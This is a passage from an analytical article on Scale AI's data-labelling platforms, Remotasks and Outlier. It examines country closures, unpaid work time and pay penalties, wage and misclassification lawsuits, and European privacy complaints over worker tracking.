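Its questions were well chosen, however. The members asked what hourly wages each company had required since 2020, how it estimated the time for a task, and whether workers could always appeal to a human. They also asked whether companies paid out all stored wages before suspending an account and, if not, how much money workers had forfeited each year. Benz, a 36-year-old tasker, had told the Post that he lost more than $150 this way. The members requested written answers by 11 October but did not issue a subpoena, so Wang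 had no legal duty to reply.

### The closures of March 2024

Six months later Remotasks stopped work in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes an email telling Kenyan users that the platform was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024". In it, Remotasks promised to pay for completed work but gave no specific reason for the closure.

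Remotasks gave Kenyan workers little or no notice. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) reports that some users said they received the email the week before the website blocked Kenyans on 12 March. TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* (2024) quotes another version, which announced the end of operations "effective immediately". Scale had still not commented by 30 March, when Computerworld's *Scale cuts off subsidiary's remote workers in several countries* (2024) relayed an investigation by the news site Rest of World. Remotasks later promised 30 days' notice of contract changes, but it is not clear that this would cover the closure of a whole country.

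Okinyi (2024) reports in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts were closed in African countries. Okinyi had worked on the platform in Nairobi and interviewed others who lost their work. Scale said that most of the 240,000 people on Remotasks in 2023 were part-time or had another main income. Even if that was true of 90 per cent of them, the other 24,000 depended on the platform. Fairwork surveyed 776 workers on 16 platforms for its 2025 ratings, and 58 per cent said such work was their main source of income.

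### What the evidence has in common

Scale's survey and the company's critics agree that flexibility appeals to workers. The data workers Fairwork surveyed in 2023 named it, along with earning money from home, as a reason for joining such platforms. Fairwork and the Post also agree on a weakness in how Remotasks paid people. Fairwork could not verify that the platform paid for all completed work, and a month later the Post found workers who had gone unpaid. Each conducted its own interviews, so the Post was not just repeating Fairwork's finding.

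The Post's interviews do not contradict Scale's survey, because a tasker can lose a payment and still give the platform a good rating months later. The interviews establish that particular people had payment problems, Fairwork's score depends on what a platform can prove, and the survey records how satisfied its respondents felt. None of the three gives the hourly earnings of a typical Remotasks worker. Scale is in the best position to calculate that figure, because it knows what it pays workers and told Fairwork that it continuously tracks their activity.

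## Outlier: contributors' accounts, lawsuits and privacy complaints

Scale built Outlier for language-model work, so Wang's description of an expert workforce should fit it better than it fits Remotasks. The contributors who have spoken to reporters and researchers about Outlier are mostly well educated, as he said. But they complain of unpaid hours and reduced or missing payments, as Remotasks workers did.

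### Who works on Outlier

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes how John, who lives in Brighton, noticed an Outlier advertisement in December 2024. He was about to start a PhD in literature and wanted extra income. A contributor identified by the pseudonym Clara worked on the platform for two years. She told Carrer that she started as a student with no job, while moving house, and needed money for rent and going out with friends.

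Neither is quite the PhD, doctor or lawyer Wang talked about. A doctoral student can do expert work, such as finding the faulty step in a proof, but one who needs the money for rent can't leave a badly paid project as easily as a practising doctor can.

A study published on 15 October 2026 covers more people. Researchers from DiPLab, a Paris-based group that studies the working conditions behind AI, and Reversing.Works, a collective that does technical analysis to support gig workers' unions, interviewed 35 European contributors. The contributors earned about €1,200 a month on average, which Carrer puts at 30 per cent below the cost of living. They remembered recruitment advertisements promising up to $30 or $40 an hour. At $35 an hour, €1,200 is roughly 40 hours' pay, or about ten hours a week. That would be good side income if they worked only those hours, but a poor wage if they also spent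 most of the week waiting for tasks, and the monthly average doesn't show which was the case.

Scale claimed to have tens of thousands of contributors in more than 9,000 U.S. cities and towns, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If there were 50,000, that would average five or six per city or town, so few are likely to know a colleague in person.

Some people work on Outlier under identities that aren't their own. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in European accounts, where one advertisement showed a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard, promised more than $1,000 a week and offered proxies, which hide a user's location. Anyone who buys such an account takes over the qualifications attached to it, so a count of graduates on the platform could be too high. Scale also has a good reason to check identities more than once, since a check at sign-up won't catch an account that is sold later.

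Many contributors may well be content. A Scale spokesperson said in September 2025 that the feedback the company received was "overwhelmingly positive", and the Oxford Economics study that Scale commissioned also found annotators who valued the work. Working from home for $30 an hour, with no minimum hours, is a good offer for a student if tasks are available. Like the Post's interviews about Remotasks, the accounts below cannot show how common the problems are.

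### Expert workers on ordinary tasks

Wang's account combines claims about the workers and their work, but Outlier can recruit many graduates and still give them tasks that require no degree.

In the Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (April 2026), Outlier contributors described collecting material from people's personal social media profiles and labelling disturbing content. The investigation raised concerns about the use of copyrighted artwork and information about minors. Eastern Eye notes that this contrasts with how Outlier is often pitched, as skilled work for people with professional backgrounds.

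Scale replied that it had specifically told contributors not to use copyrighted material, according to *Meta and Scale AI Used Gig Workers to Scrape Your Social Media*, a blog post by the software company Redact. Several workers disputed this. Both sides could be describing their experience accurately if the written instructions included the rule but reviewers did not enforce it.

Gathering pictures from strangers' profiles takes patience and some judgement about what is private, but no medical training. Scale may prefer graduates for such work because they can follow long instructions, or because it wants them available for harder projects. These tasks mean that a contributor's degree is poor evidence of the work they do each day. They do not disprove what Wang said in 2024, because the investigation appeared ten months after he stepped down as chief executive and many other projects need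 experts.

### How $30 an hour becomes $15

Outlier releases tasks in batches that several contributors can see at once, and whoever clicks first gets the task. When a batch runs out, contributors don't know when the next one will come, and Outlier doesn't pay them for the wait. Tasks usually have a limit of about 20 minutes, and the interviewees said their pay was halved if they went over it. Clara confirmed this to Carrer and said she worked as fast as she could because otherwise "the others would steal my work".

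At $30 an hour, a 20-minute task pays $10. A contributor who takes 25 minutes and is paid half that amount earns $5, or $12 an hour. Five extra minutes of thought therefore cut the hourly rate by 60 per cent. This is an odd incentive for a company whose founder said AI lacked records of careful human reasoning. Scale does need some limit, because contributors paid by the hour could otherwise leave tasks open without working on them. Letting a reviewer approve extra time for hard problems would be fairer than cutting pay automatically.

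Unpaid time also lowers what people earn per hour, as Fairwork found on Remotasks and similar platforms. Amber Rogowicz, who worked for Outlier from March to June 2024, filed a lawsuit centred on unpaid time on 3 January 2025. She said she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because Outlier did not pay for reading instructions or for training. She put her effective pay at $15 an hour, when California's minimum was $16. If her figures for hours and pay describe the same days, Outlier paid her $30 per paid hour, which is within the range it advertised.

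On those figures, another 20 paid minutes a day would have brought her average up to the minimum. An employee in California is also owed time and a half after eight hours, which would raise the legal minimum for her ten-hour day from $160 to $176, compared with the $150 she earned. The shortfall is small enough that the case could depend on how long she spent on instructions and training, which Outlier's activity records might show.

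### Contractors or employees?

Rogowicz could claim the minimum wage only if the law counted her as an employee. Steve McKinney, another former worker, had raised the same issue a month earlier in a proposed class action in San Francisco Superior Court. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) summarises his claim that Outlier recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce or deny their payments. McKinney also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of contributors' computers, docked pay when tasks ran over the estimated time, and moved people to projects that paid less. According to Benzinga, he asked the court for restitution, punitive damages and a change in how Scale classifies its workers.

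McKinney's claim about time limits closely matches what contributors in Europe said. The accounts are not entirely independent, because the European researchers had collected complaints from Californian workers and may have asked about the same problem. But Clara also described the penalty to a journalist from her own experience, so McKinney's case is unlikely to have been a one-off error.

California presumes that a worker is an employee. Under its "ABC" test, a company that wants to treat someone as a contractor must normally show all of the following:

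- (A) the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work;
- (B) the work is outside the company's usual business;
- (C) the worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Contributors choose their own hours, which helps Scale on part A, though time limits and screenshots count against it. A freelance programmer might meet part C, but a literature student probably would not. Part B looks hardest for Scale. *Scale AI sued by former worker alleging unlawful business practices* (Gold, 2024) reports the suit's claim that these workers generate much of Scale's product. Wang's description of Scale as a "data foundry" fits that claim well, since a foundry makes things and contributors make Scale's data. Scale could argue that it runs a marketplace where independent people sell their skills, or that one of the law's exemptions applies. A court would look at how Scale operates,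 not at how Wang describes it, but the marketplace argument is difficult for a company that writes the instructions, sets the price and delivers the finished data under its own name.

Clarkson Law Firm, which represents workers in a misclassification case against Scale, says the company made them view gruesome content without guidelines or support, and that this traumatised many of them. A separate lawsuit in January 2025 alleged psychological harm. Somebody has to work with such material to teach a chatbot to refuse requests for it, so the dispute is about how Scale handles the risk. A warning and a right to refuse would protect contributors less than they seem to if refusing left them with no other paid task that day.

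All of these are one side's claims, and lawyers write complaints to persuade. A US Department of Labor investigation of Scale also became public in March 2025, while Wang was still chief executive, and TechCrunch later reported that the department had dropped it that summer. This is mildly good news for Scale, but it does not settle the Californian cases, because federal law uses a looser test for who can be a contractor and an agency can drop an investigation for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. By September 2025 San Francisco's Office of Labor Standards Enforcement was making its own inquiries. Scale's spokesperson responded that its teams "work hard to ensure contributors are paid fairly".

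### Five complaints about tracking

European contributors have challenged Scale through privacy law instead. On 27 October 2026, noyb and its partners filed five complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands received one each, and Austria's received two. Each complaint is on behalf of an individual Outlier worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Because Scale has no main office in the EU, no single regulator takes the lead, and the four could reach different conclusions about the same software.

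The complaints draw on the DiPLab study. An analysis written by ChatGPT, which Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*, describes the study as combining the interviews, 94 instruction manuals and browser traffic from 11 workers. The researchers planned from the start to use their results in legal action, which is a reason to check their interpretations, but the traffic recordings are harder to slant.

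A network capture records which other companies a browser contacts when it opens a web page containing their code. A worker's capture from 22 May 2026, used in the Dutch complaint, showed connections to trackers linked to seven companies or services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, which makes software that records how people use a website. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent requests every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of the whole work session.

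Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the complaints, though not every contributor encountered that many, and the study identified 16 pieces of tracking software. A capture is good evidence that a worker's browser contacted LinkedIn, but it does not establish which cookie settings the worker had chosen or what LinkedIn did with the information. Outlier's cookie policy offers choices about analytical and advertising cookies, so Scale's consent records for these workers will matter a great deal.

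The evidence is weaker for Carrer's report that workers' data went to AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies are on a list of possible subcontractors published by Persona, the firm that checks Outlier workers' identities. But according to the analysis Hetzscholdt published, Persona marks them as conditional and does not use every company on the list for every service. The list gives regulators a reason to ask where the data went, but it does not prove that an AI developer received images of any worker's face or passport.

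The workers also object to the identity checks themselves. Persona asks for an identity document and a video of the face, and workers say it repeated the checks without explanation. The trade in accounts gives Scale a reason to repeat the checks, since this is one of the few ways to catch someone using a bought account. It does not explain why Scale could not tell workers the reason, or how often a check is necessary.

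Four contributors said they had asked Scale for their personal data and received no answer. This may be the easiest grievance to decide, because Scale's files would show whether it replied. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond, with an extension for complex requests. A reply also matters for pay, because contributors need to know what Scale recorded about them to contest a suspension.

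### Disclosed, but agreed to?

In a statement to Reuters on 28 October, Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it disclosed its practices and required contributors' consent. It said it used the tools to check identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It also said it did not sell contributors' data or use it to train customers' models. The statement came from the company, not Wang, who had left the chief executive's job 16 months earlier. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

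The claim of disclosure is largely right. In *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, Popular AI (2026) found that Outlier's March 2026 privacy policy covers facial measurements, activity records and the sharing of personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. A contributor who read the policy would have been warned about much of what noyb objects to.

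Consent is harder to establish because European law requires people to give it freely, and it is doubtful that they do when the alternative is to lose the work. Fraud prevention explains Scale's use of Persona, and perhaps a recording of how someone completes a task, but it does not explain why Facebook or LinkedIn should receive details of the page a contributor is working on. Advertisers commonly use such trackers to learn which advertisements brought people to a site, and Scale could measure its recruitment that way without running them on the pages where people work. If the page details identify a project, the trackers might undermine the customer secrecy that Scale gave as its reason for running Remotasks under another name.

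Scale has a separate tool that records contributors' screens on some projects. It takes a screenshot about once a minute and can capture other tabs and private notifications. Scale normally deletes the screenshots after seven days but can keep video for 90. In a notice dated 19 August 2026, Scale bases this recording on "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, a legal ground that requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights, and not on consent. Contributors who refuse can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid work on the projects that require recording. Scale's public emphasis on consent is therefore misleading for this tool, even though contributors switch it on themselves.

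The notice also allows automated detections to lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases on the basis of a single picture. Someone who works 20 hours a week under this tool for 50 weeks generates about 60,000 pictures. Suppose the software wrongly flags only one picture in 100,000, at random. The chance of at least one false alarm in the year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^60,000

or about 45 per cent. Most false alarms would presumably be minor, and a person might catch the serious ones before they cost anybody money. With monitoring this frequent, though, even very accurate software will sometimes accuse honest people, and whether they get paid will depend on how well Scale handles their appeals.
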